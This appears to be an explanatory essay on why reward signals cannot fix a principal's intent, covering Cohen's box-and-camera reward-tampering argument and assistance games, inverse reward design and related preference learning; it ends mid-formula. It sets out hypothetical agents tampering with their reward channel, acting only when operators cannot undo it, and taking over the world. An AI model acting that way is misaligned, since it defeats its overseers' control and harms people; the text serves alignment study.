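# Inferring a principal's intent through a channel separate from the reward signal

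## Why can a reward signal not settle what the principal wants?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent takes actions and after each one receives some observations and a number called the reward. It learns from its history which actions tend to bring more reward later, and chooses its actions accordingly. Engineers use the method when a task needs long-term planning and copying a human would not be enough. It also seems to offer a way to give a machine a goal, because people can assign high rewards to whatever they want more of and let the agent work out how to achieve it.

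The *principal* is the person or group whose goals the agent should serve. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything the agent has seen so far. The *reward signal* is the number that physically reaches the agent. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a value to states or events in the world, whether or not anyone passes that value on to the agent. A *prior* is the probability an agent gives a hypothesis before it looks at some data, and a *posterior* is the probability it gives afterwards.

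The problem starts with the gap between the reward signal and the reward function. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the field's critical assumption is that one special observation, the reward signal, corresponds to how desirable the present state of affairs is. Something in the world has to maintain that correspondence. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), some reinforcement learning texts treat the signal and the function as identical, while others take the signal to carry limited and perhaps distorted information about the true function. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, reward is an additional communication channel, included because an agent that can pursue many goals needs some way to learn which one it has. But the agent's goal is then defined as maximising what comes through that channel, so the means of conveying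 the goal becomes the goal itself.

In telecommunications, a message is *out-of-band* when it travels outside the main channel, as when a website confirms a login by text message. Here the main channel is the reward signal, and an out-of-band channel is any other source of evidence about what the principal wants, such as what the principal does, writes or corrects. The argument for needing one is that reward data, however plentiful and accurate, cannot determine what the principal wants.

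### The box and the camera

That argument comes from Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They analysed an idealised agent whose observations inform it about its goal, and found that it can never separate the message (the reward) from the referent (whatever the reward was supposed to indicate about the world). Michael Cohen explained the reasoning step by step in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

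The thought experiment assumes that we can already measure how good the world is. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always the correct measure of how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. To have an AI make the world better, the natural plan is to let the agent see the number, learn how its actions change it, and choose the actions that raise it. But the agent runs on a computer and the box is somewhere else. So someone points a camera at the box, software converts the image of the digits into a number, and the agent receives that number as its reward. If the reward came from economic statistics sent over the internet instead, there would still be a physical system between the agent and the thing that matters.

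Cohen argued that a reinforcement learning algorithm has a place for actions, observations and rewards, but no obvious place to put an instruction such as "make the world better" so that it would govern the choice of actions in the way its author meant. He had seen no convincing proposal for doing this, though he did not claim it was impossible.

An agent that tries to explain its past rewards will find two hypotheses that fit them equally well. In the *distal model*, the goal is the state of the world that the signal is about, so reward equals the number the box displays. In the *proximal model*, the goal is the signal itself, so reward equals the number the camera captures. "Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means near it.

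The proximal model has many versions. Reward might equal the number on the wire behind the camera, or the content of one cell of computer memory. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider the memory version in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They note that reinforcement learning theory places the mechanism that provides reward outside the agent's environment, but for a general-purpose agent acting in the real world, the computer that stores the reward values is part of the environment like any other object.

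Bayes' rule shows exactly how little the agent's history helps. Write D for the distal model and X for the proximal one. Then

P(D | data) / P(X | data) = [P(D) / P(X)] × [P(data | D) / P(data | X)]

The left side is the posterior odds. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how strongly each model predicted what the agent saw. If nobody has blocked or altered the camera's view, the number on the box and the number in the camera have matched at every step, so both models made the same predictions. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. An agent that began with odds of 50 to 1 for the distal model would still have those odds after a million more such steps. The *reward-channel identification problem* is that undisturbed past data fit the distal and proximal models equally well, so any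 preference the agent has between them came from its prior.

### From an ambiguity to a reason to act

This ambiguity may be harmless by itself. An agent that never looked into the difference could go on improving the world, since that raises both numbers. Cohen and colleagues reach their conclusion "given a few assumptions", and those assumptions give the agent a motive to act on the ambiguity.

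They begin with competence. A sufficiently advanced agent, Cohen assumes, forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and does this at least as well as a person would. His illustration is an agent that meets a series of unfamiliar video games and plays each one fifty times. To score well it must use the first few plays to guess what earns points, check the guess, and spend the remaining plays exploiting the answer. He grants that some narrow tasks need nothing of the sort, because a fixed policy can perform them without any reasoning about what the task is. (Whether the networks that people actually train come to care about reward at all is a separate, empirical question.)

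The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognizing the value of information. Such an agent should test two hypotheses if they are comparably plausible, the future is long and the test is easy to run, but not if one is a billion times likelier than the other and only the next five rewards count. Cohen expected ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that plan like this, but he insisted on listing it as an assumption because a pessimistic agent he had designed violates it. That agent judges each plan by the worst forecast among the models that fit its past well, so it tends to rate untried experiments poorly.

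Third, the agent must not find the proximal model far less plausible than the distal one from the outset. Cohen says that whether this condition holds depends on the setting, and he gives chess as an example where it fails. "Reward comes when I win at chess" is a very simple hypothesis. The proximal alternative has to add that there is a planet, that a computer on it is simulating a chess game, and that reward follows when this computer registers a win. A chess program has no other use for these details, so all of them count as extra complexity in the proximal model. An agent that does general work in the world needs to understand computers, cameras and infrastructure anyway, and once it has a detailed model of them, the hypothesis that reward depends on what the camera records adds hardly any complexity.

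The agent must also have a test that takes little effort. In the box example, it can write a different number on a sheet of paper, hold the paper between the box and the camera, and see which number it receives as reward. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent can usually find such a test. Chess is again the difficult case, because it's hard to see which pawn moves would expose the computer behind the game.

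The last of the five is that the agent can gain from controlling the signal, and Cohen puts it strongly: given a rich enough set of possible actions, there is probably some way to take over the world. Why anything so drastic? An agent that merely held up a sheet of paper reading "1" would alarm its operators, who would switch it off, and that is a poor plan for long-run reward. On his account tampering pays only when nobody can undo it. Nor is there a natural stopping point, because nothing in reward maximisation counts effort as a cost. If more resources can cut the chance of ever losing the maximal reward from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent has a reason to spend them, on defences against comets if need be. (Cohen lists a sixth assumption separately, that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat weaker opponents who tried to stop it.)

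The first four assumptions concern learning and planning, and they are enough to make the agent test what determines its reward. The fifth is a guess about how vulnerable the world is, and someone could accept the first four and still doubt that a takeover is possible. Cohen proposes designs meant to make the fifth assumption false, such as sealing the agent and its operator in a room and counting only the rewards that arrive before the door opens.

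One of the hosts of Hear This Idea asked whether the ambiguity mattered, or whether the danger came entirely from the agent's motive to prevent interference. Cohen answered that an agent convinced of the distal model would be maximising how good the world is, given the stipulation about the box. It might still seek power to do so. If the box were replaced by a person who types in how satisfied they are, even that motive would weaken, since the person would presumably not be satisfied with a takeover. I think this is right about the structure of the argument, in that the ambiguity determines what the agent would want power for.

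### What a test is worth

Some invented numbers show how the assumptions combine. Let the prior odds be 50 to 1 for the distal model, so that the proximal model has a probability of 1/51, or just under 2 per cent. Let a decisive test cost 10 units of reward. And suppose that, if the proximal model is true, an agent that knows it can earn 0.2 units more per step by controlling the camera's view than by serving the box. Over N remaining steps the expected gain from testing is

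(1/51) × 0.2 × N

For a million steps this comes to about 3,900 units, against a cost of 10. For a hundred steps it comes to about 0.4, and the test isn't worth running. The break-even point lies at 2,550 steps. (The sum supposes that without a test the agent would act on the distal model. It would, provided that controlling the camera costs it more than 0.004 units per step when the distal model is true.)

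So an agent can be 98 per cent confident in the hypothesis its designers hoped for and still have an overwhelming reason to test it. At a hundred steps, the short horizon protects the designers. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave in the way he fears, because an experiment would take up too much of its horizon. But he cautions that if an agent counts only the rewards of the next hour and could break the clock that ends the hour, what matters is how long it would take to break the clock.

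The same calculation gives a different result for chess. If the odds are a billion to one, the test is worth 0.0002 units over a million steps. The agent would need a horizon of about 50 billion steps to make up for the 10 units it loses by testing.

### Why the test comes out one way

Suppose the agent goes ahead. The box displays 0.4, the paper in front of the camera reads 0.9, and the agent receives a reward of 0.9. The proximal model predicted this. The distal model predicted 0.4, so it fits the result only if there was a fault. If the distal model assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to the software misreading the digits in just this way, the odds go from 50 to 1 in its favour to 20 to 1 against it. If such faults are independent, a second trial with the same result makes the odds 20,000 to 1 against it.

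No experiment on this channel can favour the distal model, because everything that travels from the box to the agent passes through the camera. A change at the camera alters the reward whatever the box displays, while the reward stays the same if the camera misses a change at the box. In Cohen's view, the two models are equally correct as long as the agent leaves the channel alone, and they differ only because the agent has the option of interfering with it.

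Strictly, the paper refutes only a prediction about which number will arrive. The principal's wishes have not changed, and a principal who saw the paper would say so. But an agent built to maximise the reward it receives has no use for that statement unless it comes through the reward channel, where it is one more reward to explain. Under the proximal reading of the goal, by contrast, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased its principal, and, as Cohen and colleagues put it, "no observation can refute that".

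A host asked Cohen whether the designers could run the paper test themselves, early on, and tell the agent to disregard the result. Cohen imagined a button that marks a reward as invalid, which the operators would press while holding up the paper. The distal model is unchanged. The proximal model only needs to be amended so that reward is the number the camera sees as long as nobody is pressing the button. The amended model can assign any number to the reward while the button is pressed, since no valid reward arrives to contradict it. Both models then fit all the observations again, and the likelihood ratio returns to 1.

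The button still has some effect, because the amended proximal model is slightly more complicated. Suppose an agent's prior halves with each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis. Ten extra bits would then raise the odds against the amended model from 50 to 1 to 51,200 to 1. Over a million steps, the test would be worth only 3.9 units, less than the agent would lose by running it, though over ten million steps it would again be worth running. Cohen thought it worth investigating whether many such manoeuvres could add enough complexity to keep an agent from considering the proximal model at all. He offered no evidence that they could, and his own point about agents that already model their surroundings in detail suggests that each added clause would add little complexity. Even if the manoeuvres worked, they would do so by changing the agent's prior, and the data would still not show which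 model is correct.

Philosophers of mind call a version of this puzzle the problem of distal content, and Cohen took his terms from it. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson describes the problem as explaining why a mental representation is about a snake when a snake-shaped image on the retina causes it just as reliably. Garson favours Fred Dretske's answer. If an animal can detect the snake by sight and also by sound, and both routes lead to the same inner state, there is no more reason to think the state is about the image than about the noise, leaving the snake as the remaining candidate. The standard objection is that the state might be about "this image or that noise". Dretske replied that an animal that keeps learning new cues has no fixed list of them to join with "or".

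Karen Neander gives a different answer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. She argues that evolution selected the visual system for responding to retinal images as a means of responding to objects. Applying Bayes' rule to a list of rewards doesn't reveal what is a means to what. Dretske's answer is more suggestive for an engineer because it recommends more than one route to the same object. But the objection to it also applies here, since the button was a kind of second route and the proximal model accommodated it by adding a clause.

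### A different fault from a badly specified reward

People who worry about reward usually worry that designers will reward the wrong thing, which is a different problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises it. The agent does not know the true reward function, which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, so it optimises a proxy. Designers might infer this proxy from, for instance, a model of how people choose between pairs of recorded behaviours. Harm then comes from the difference between the proxy and the true reward function.

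Two examples involving dogs illustrate the difference. Both come from evidence given to MPs in January 2023 for the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Michael Osborne described a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and then began pushing children in so it could rescue them. People had rewarded rescues when they wanted children to be safe, and a better rule would have helped. Cohen described a dog that learns tricks for treats until it finds the treat cupboard, and no change to the rule about which tricks earn treats would keep it out of the cupboard.

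The magic box's number is exactly what people care about, so the proxy matches the true function and the first fault is absent by construction, but the ambiguity remains. For this reason Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming", often illustrated by a boat in a video game that collects bonus items and neglects the race. The term suggests that someone could have written the reward correctly with more careful thought. He claims that even a correct reward has to reach the agent by some physical route.

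Real systems can have both faults, and it is less clear which matters more. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he did not regard misspecification as such a huge problem. He said a world that truly maximised one person's reported satisfaction would not be quite what we want, but would have to be pretty good. Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, later called specifying goals a fundamental difficulty, however. In one of their examples, an AI with the goal of reducing deadly disease achieves it by eliminating all life.

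Bengio and colleagues also discuss a third fault, goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is right but the agent learns the wrong goal from it. In one experiment, an agent received reward only for collecting a coin that usually lay at the end of a video game level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Bengio and colleagues class reward tampering as an unusual kind of misgeneralisation because they argue that it is the only correct way to generalise from the rewards. They compare it to a bear cub that performs for fish and grows into an adult that can take the fish. More reward data can correct the coin agent's error, because if the coin moves often enough during training, the rewards will favour the right hypothesis. In the example of the box and the camera, however, the experiment that separates the hypotheses favours the wrong one.

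That gives designers a reason to look for evidence about the goal outside the reward channel. They may not find it there, and Cohen himself thinks that recordings of human behaviour can be interpreted in much the same two ways.

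## How does an assistance game learn a goal without maximising a reward signal?

The most obvious evidence outside the reward channel is what the principal does. An observer who sees someone fill a kettle every morning can infer, without a reward signal, that the person probably wants a hot drink. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) formalises this kind of inference by starting from observed behaviour and inferring the reward function that would explain it. This is the reverse of planning, which starts from a reward function and produces behaviour that scores well under it.

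Researchers once thought inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) offered the outline of a full solution. The retrospective *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* describes a naive version, which was to take a large database of human behaviour, such as the internet, run IRL on it to recover a reward function that represents human values, and then train an AI to maximise that function.

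Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two faults in using IRL so directly. One is that the robot would take on the human's desires as its own. People's behaviour in the morning often reveals a wish for coffee, but the robot should not come to want coffee itself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave a fuller version to Daniel Filan, host of the AI X-risk Research Podcast. A robot that watches someone's morning routine and naively optimises what it has inferred will wash its own face and then try to drink coffee, when the person wants to come out of the bathroom and find the coffee made. This fault is easy to repair by giving the robot a fixed objective of maximising reward for the human, which it pursues better as it learns the human's reward function.

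IRL's other, deeper fault is that it assumes the person performs the task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching. But a person who knows that a robot is learning from her has reason to behave differently, because making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot. She would do better to explain the steps, show where she keeps the spare coffee and demonstrate what to do when the pot has stood on the hot plate too long. The robot might also ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard IRL doesn't account for this teaching or questioning. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that it doesn't allow a person to describe a goal in words either, because an IRL system would treat her speech only as a demonstration of how she would like it to talk.

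### The definition of the game

An *assistance game* is a cooperative game in which a human and an agent share one reward function that only the human knows. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is its simplest form, with one human, H, as the principal and one robot, R, as the agent. A CIRL game has the following parts, illustrated with a kitchen example.

- **S** is the set of world states. A state might record where the cups are and whether the kettle is full.
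- **A^H** and **A^R** are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- **T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R)** is the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
- **Θ** is the set of possible goal parameters. The *goal parameter* θ is the hidden quantity that fixes which reward function is the true one. Here it is either "tea" or "coffee".
- **R(s, a^H, a^R; θ)** is the shared reward function. Once θ is fixed, it assigns a number to every combination of state and actions.
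- **P₀(s, θ)** is the probability of each starting state and goal before anyone acts. Both players know it.
- **γ** is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step that it lies in the future.

The game starts with a state and a goal θ drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ, which stays the same throughout. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did, and the state changes according to T. Both players receive the same payoff, the discounted sum of R under the true θ.

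Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formally define the robot's policy as a mapping from the history of states and both players' actions to the robot's next action. That history contains no rewards, so although they write that both players "receive" reward at each step, the robot never observes the rewards used to score the game. Apart from what the starting state reveals, the robot can learn θ only from what the human does. Because the players share a payoff, both benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns, so the designers don't need to add a separate incentive for either.

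Economists study a related problem in which an employer sets incentives for an employee who has desires of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold that misalignment in AI instead arises entirely from what the agent doesn't know, because anyone who could characterise the correct reward function could program it in. Cohen's example of the box and the camera counts against the claim that being able to characterise the function is enough to program it in.

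### Two reaches for the kettle

To learn from behaviour the robot needs a *human model*, also called a likelihood, which states how probable each human action is under each possible goal. A common choice is to assume that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that she chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability:

P(a | θ) = exp(β·Q(a, θ)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′, θ))

Q(a, θ) is the value of action a to someone with goal θ, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ she could have taken. The parameter β sets how reliably she picks better actions. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best one.

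Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to a person wanting tea or coffee. She can reach for the kettle or the coffee machine, the action that suits her goal is worth 1 unit more than the other, and β = 2. She then reaches for the kettle with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, if she wants tea, and 0.12 if she wants coffee. By Bayes' rule, seeing her reach for the kettle multiplies the odds on tea by e², about 7.4, which raises the robot's probability for tea from 0.5 to 0.88. A second reach, if it is an independent choice, multiplies the odds by 7.4 again and raises the probability to 0.98.

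The robot's belief about which drink the person wants affects whether it should ask or serve. Suppose the right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth −2, and interrupting the person to ask subtracts 0.2. The robot always serves the right drink after asking, so asking is worth 0.8. Serving tea without asking is worth 3p − 2, where p is the probability the robot assigns to the person wanting tea. This is −0.5 before the first reach, 0.64 after it and 0.95 after the second. If its only options are to ask or to serve, the robot should ask until p passes 0.93 and then serve tea, having learned the goal without receiving a reward signal.

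The result depends on β. If the robot had assumed β = 5, a single reach would have raised its belief to 0.993, and it would have served tea without asking. A mistaken model of the human can make a robot confident too early, and there are limits to what behaviour can reveal under any model.

### Why the game is easier to solve than it looks

In this example the person's way of choosing was fixed. In the full game she can choose her behaviour based on what the robot will infer from it, and the robot can take this into account, so solving the game means finding the best pair of policies. This is extremely hard in general when two cooperating players each have private observations, because each must reason about everything the other might have seen. The general problem is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, and the running time of algorithms for it grows doubly exponentially.

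In CIRL, the human's only private information is her goal, θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both of them can see. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human follows the rule for her own θ, and the coordinator observes her action and updates its belief about θ. The game is now a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker acts without seeing the full state. The paper's first theorem shows that the POMDP needs only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, so a kitchen with 100 states and 2 possible goals needs 200. For any pair of policies in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same total reward. A corollary is that at least one optimal pair depends only on the current state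 and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it reached that belief.

The difficulty partly returns because the number of rules the coordinator can choose from for the human grows rapidly with the number of goals. If she has five actions, there are 25 possible rules for two goals and about 95 trillion for 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced problem may still be very challenging, and that the reduction assumes designers could program the human to follow an agreed policy, which is clearly infeasible.

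The second concession is more serious. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studied a robot that helps a person choose among options whose payoffs the person is still discovering. The pair can learn as fast as possible if the person treats her choices purely as a code, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes those choices using a different scheme.

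Many later systems avoid having to agree on a code by fixing a model of the person and treating her as part of the robot's environment. The robot must still plan without seeing θ or knowing her next action, so a large-scale solver such as *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains a neural network to predict both. Theoretical work on learning while playing is more recent. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues present what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games repeated many times. They measure success by "assistance regret", the gap between what the two players earned and what the best joint policies would have earned in hindsight.

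### When an expert should act as a teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that a person who demonstrates a task perfectly may be a worse teacher than one who accepts a small loss. In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The goal parameter θ is at first equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

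The paper's second theorem is that the robot's best plan is to act as though θ equalled the average of its remaining belief, since it will learn nothing more after it has watched. Suppose that θ = 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. An expert who cares only about her own two items makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes it is watching such an expert concludes that θ is below 0.5, so it acts on the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she had made one of each, her items would have been worth only 1, but the robot would have inferred that she valued the two equally and made 50 of each, worth 50. The pair's total would have been about 4.1 higher.

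The same comparison shows when the human does better by teaching. Making one of each leads to a total of 51, and making two staples leads to 92 × (1 − θ), so the mixed demonstration is better when θ is above 41/92 and, by symmetry, below 51/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the same bounds for the equilibrium of the game, in which each player's policy is the best reply to the other's. IRL's assumption about the human is therefore unstable, because if the robot expects an expert, the human has a reason to stop behaving like one. Averaged over all values of θ, though, the gain in this example is only about 0.27 units on a total of 69, because most people in this game have a clear preference and demonstrate it anyway.

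Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a richer setting. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of an episode, and the robot then took over from a random position. The reward at each location depended on either 3 or 10 features. For each case, the researchers drew 500 random sets of reward parameters and compared an expert demonstration with an instructive one for each set. The expert went straight to the location with the highest reward and stayed there. The instructive demonstrator also visited other good locations, so that the features along its path matched what the robot would expect to see under the true reward function.

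Their main measure was regret, the value the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true parameters. They also measured how far the inferred rewards, and the behaviour those rewards implied, were from the truth. The instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 in each case). These differences were very unlikely to be due to chance, but the statistics don't measure how large they were. No people took part, and the instructive demonstrator was an algorithm that knew how the robot would learn. The experiment therefore shows what a well-informed teacher could achieve, but not whether people teach that way.

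A follow-up varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, using a parameter that plays the same role as β. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfection, it predicts the same path for many different goals, so the human can't show which one she has.

### Reward and information about reward

An assistance game can still include a reward signal. The principal may press a button when she is pleased, and the robot may see it. Standard reinforcement learning treats such signals as the reward itself. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, argues that they should instead count as reports on the reward, which accumulates separately according to what the human actually prefers. This distinction is central to his answer to reward tampering, because an agent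 that takes control of the signal then gains no reward by doing so and loses information it needs.

In the kitchen example, suppose the robot serves tea while its belief that the person wants tea is still 0.5, and she presses her button with probability 0.9 after the right drink and 0.2 after the wrong one. A press multiplies the odds on tea by 4.5 and raises the belief to 0.82. If the robot has wired the button to always read "pressed", that reading has probability 1 whether she wanted tea or coffee, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 0.5. The robot's payoff doesn't improve either, because R depends only on the drink and θ. If rewiring the button took any effort, the robot would be worse off.

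This follows from the definition of the game, and it removes the motive for tampering in any agent that has this structure. But the designers had to write the structure in, by deciding that the button is evidence about θ and that θ concerns drinks. An agent that had to work out what its evidence is about would again face the problem of the box and the camera.

### A written reward as evidence of intent

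Like a reward signal, a reward function that an engineer writes down can be evidence of the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect lava, so she never considers it. A robot that takes her reward function literally will drive into lava if that is the shortest route. But a robot that knows which surroundings she designed the function for can infer what she did and did not consider.

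Call the function she wrote the proxy. It assigns weights w̃ to features such as grass and dirt, and her true preferences have weights w*. Inverse reward design assumes that she probably chose a proxy that would lead to good behaviour, by her own true standards, in the training environment M̃:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w*ᵀφ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average amount of each feature the robot would encounter in training if it followed the proxy, and β sets how good a designer the robot takes Alice to be. The robot applies Bayes' rule to this likelihood to get a belief about w*. There was no lava in training, so its count is zero whichever proxy Alice might have written, and her true weight on lava is multiplied by zero. Every possible value of that weight therefore explains her choice of proxy equally well, and the robot's belief about lava stays at its prior. The proxy is informative about grass, because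 the training environment contained some.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people understand language. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. They also give an approximation that needs less computation. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary IRL on these demonstrations.

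A robot that is unsure whether lava is harmful may still drive onto it. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to every weight from −10 to +10 for a lava square, and each step costs 1. The direct route takes 6 steps, two of them onto lava, and the detour takes 10. The average lava weight is 0, so the direct route scores −6 on average and the detour scores −10. A robot that plans for the average therefore takes the direct route, as the earlier theorem prescribes. In the worst case the direct route scores −26, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Inverse reward design therefore adds risk-averse planning to the inference. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several methods, such as maximising the worst-case reward for each state or for a whole trajectory, or comparing each state with a familiar baseline. Risk-averse planning would also send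 the robot around an unfamiliar surface that happened to be harmless.

The experiments took place in "Lavaland", a simulated grid with dirt, grass, lava and a target. In one test, Alice's proxy came from a training map without lava, and the robot then faced a map that had some. The literal robot drove through the lava, while the robot that used inverse reward design went around it. In another test, two sensors had always marked the same squares as targets during training, but they differed on some squares of the new map. The literal robot went to those squares because the proxy relied on the sensor that marked them as targets. The other robot went to a target that both sensors marked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then made both tests harder by removing the terrain labels, so the robot had to work from raw observations and had no indicator for lava. They report that the robot using inverse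 reward design still avoided the lava.

As with the box and the camera, past data cannot show which of the two sensors matters. The cautious robot never finds out, and looks for an outcome that is good whichever one matters, much as Cohen's pessimistic agent would.

### Comparisons, corrections, words and unbroken vases

Demonstrations and written rewards can both be treated as choices from a set of options. So can many other kinds of evidence, and the formula from the kitchen example applies to them too, provided that someone specifies what the person could have chosen instead. When a person says which of two robot movements she prefers, the options are those two movements. When she pushes a robot's arm away from a glass, she chooses the new path over the one the robot was following, and the robot can learn something about glasses in general. When she gives an instruction in words, she chooses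 the behaviours that fit it over those that fit other instructions she could have given. When she switches a robot off, she chooses stopping it over letting it continue, which suggests that its next action would have been bad.

These sources differ in how much they can convey. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration of 20 moves with five options at each could in principle carry about 46 bits. *Learning Preferences* (2022) describes how little information a comparison gives as an important limitation, since human answers are expensive in robotics. In its method, the robot chooses the questions from which it expects to learn most. An advantage of comparisons is that people can compare movements they could not perform themselves.

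Some evidence takes no effort from the principal. People have usually been acting in a place long before a robot arrives, and their preferences have left traces there. Shah and Krasheninnikov illustrated this in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (2019) with an unbroken vase and a basket of apples. An intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have taken care to walk around it, and apples gathered in a basket suggest that someone wants them there. For each possible goal, the robot calculates how probable the present state would be if people had been pursuing that goal for some time. Suppose careless people would have a one-in-ten chance of breaking the vase each day, and careful people would never break it. The vase would have a probability of only about 0.04 of surviving 30 days with careless people, so finding it whole multiplies the odds that people are careful by about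 24.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) presents the full method, which builds on a standard IRL algorithm. In small test environments, the method inferred both side effects to avoid and ways people wanted things arranged. It has the same weakness as any inference that treats people's actions as roughly rational. On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah gave the example of an agent that looks at how much effort Western countries put into food. The agent might conclude that these countries care about feeding their own citizens and only a little about feeding anyone else. Shah thought this was perhaps not what people would want the agent to learn, though it was in some sense an accurate account of what those countries care about, judging by their actions.

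### Learning the goal first, or while helping

A simpler design could also use all of this evidence. One module estimates the reward function, and a second module acts to maximise that estimate. Shah and his co-authors call this *reward learning* and argue against it in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). An agent in an assistance game also learns about θ and acts on what it learns, but it does both within a single plan. Shah told TalkRL that the benefits of assistance come from this integration, and he described three of them.

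The first is that the agent can plan around answers it doesn't have yet. For example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. A separate control module would have to act on the current estimate of what she wants, and if the fillings are equally likely, it would guess wrong two times in three. An assistive robot can include asking Alice in its plan, so it makes the crust, waits for her to come home, asks which filling she wants and finishes the pie.

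Integration also lets the agent judge which questions are worth asking. A household robot whose only task is to learn the reward function might sensibly ask when Alice likes to eat. It might also ask what colour she would paint the house and where she would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars, because each answer would tell it something about her preferences. A robot that also plans its own actions can predict that it is unlikely to need the answer about aliens, and wait to ask until it does.

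Third, the agent can help with a task while still learning what the task is. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, an assistive robot can fetch the mixing bowl right away. A reward learner that works from full demonstrations would watch her bake the whole pie and help the next time.

Shah and his co-authors concluded that alternating between the two modules, with ten steps of learning, then ten of acting, and so on, doesn't work. While the control module is acting, it can't take into account that more learning will follow, so it has no reason to make the crust and leave the choice of filling open. They also showed that an assistance game is equivalent to reward learning if all communication happens before any action. The advantage of an assistance game therefore depends on the principal still being available while the agent works.

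It also depends on an ideal agent. Shah said that the paper sets out the mathematics and discusses optimal agents without addressing how to build one. Such an agent would have to keep a probability for every reward function that Alice might have and revise them all as it watched her, which is computationally intractable. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are first of all an analytical tool. He did not think that building current systems as solutions to them would meaningfully reduce the risk from very advanced AI, because methods for tracking uncertainty about goals were not good enough.

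Shah also distinguished how a system reasons from how people train it. Training on human feedback could produce an agent that reasons as an assistance game prescribes, or one that settles on a reward function and optimises it.

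## Does inferring intent from behaviour remove the ambiguity?

An assistance game gives the robot no reward signal to seize, but the robot must still find out what the person did. In the kitchen, a camera films her, software turns the footage into a description such as "reached for the kettle", and the robot's program reads that description from a file. Cohen applies his argument about reward to this chain too. Cohen and colleagues also list inverse reinforcement learning among the proposed remedies that concern them.

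### The person and the recording

On Hear This Idea, Cohen described an agent that studies recorded human actions and tries to infer which of their consequences the person intended. The distal answer is that she wanted to do herself some good and avoid terrible harm. But each action also reliably put a human-like action into the machine that houses the agent, because the agent has to observe it somehow. The proximal model for observed behaviour, or the *recording hypothesis*, is that she acted for this second consequence. An agent that acted on this hypothesis would take over the machine and make sure that human-like actions kept arriving there.

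A small extension of the kitchen example shows why her behaviour cannot settle the matter. Let her reward function be

R = w₁·T + w₂·C

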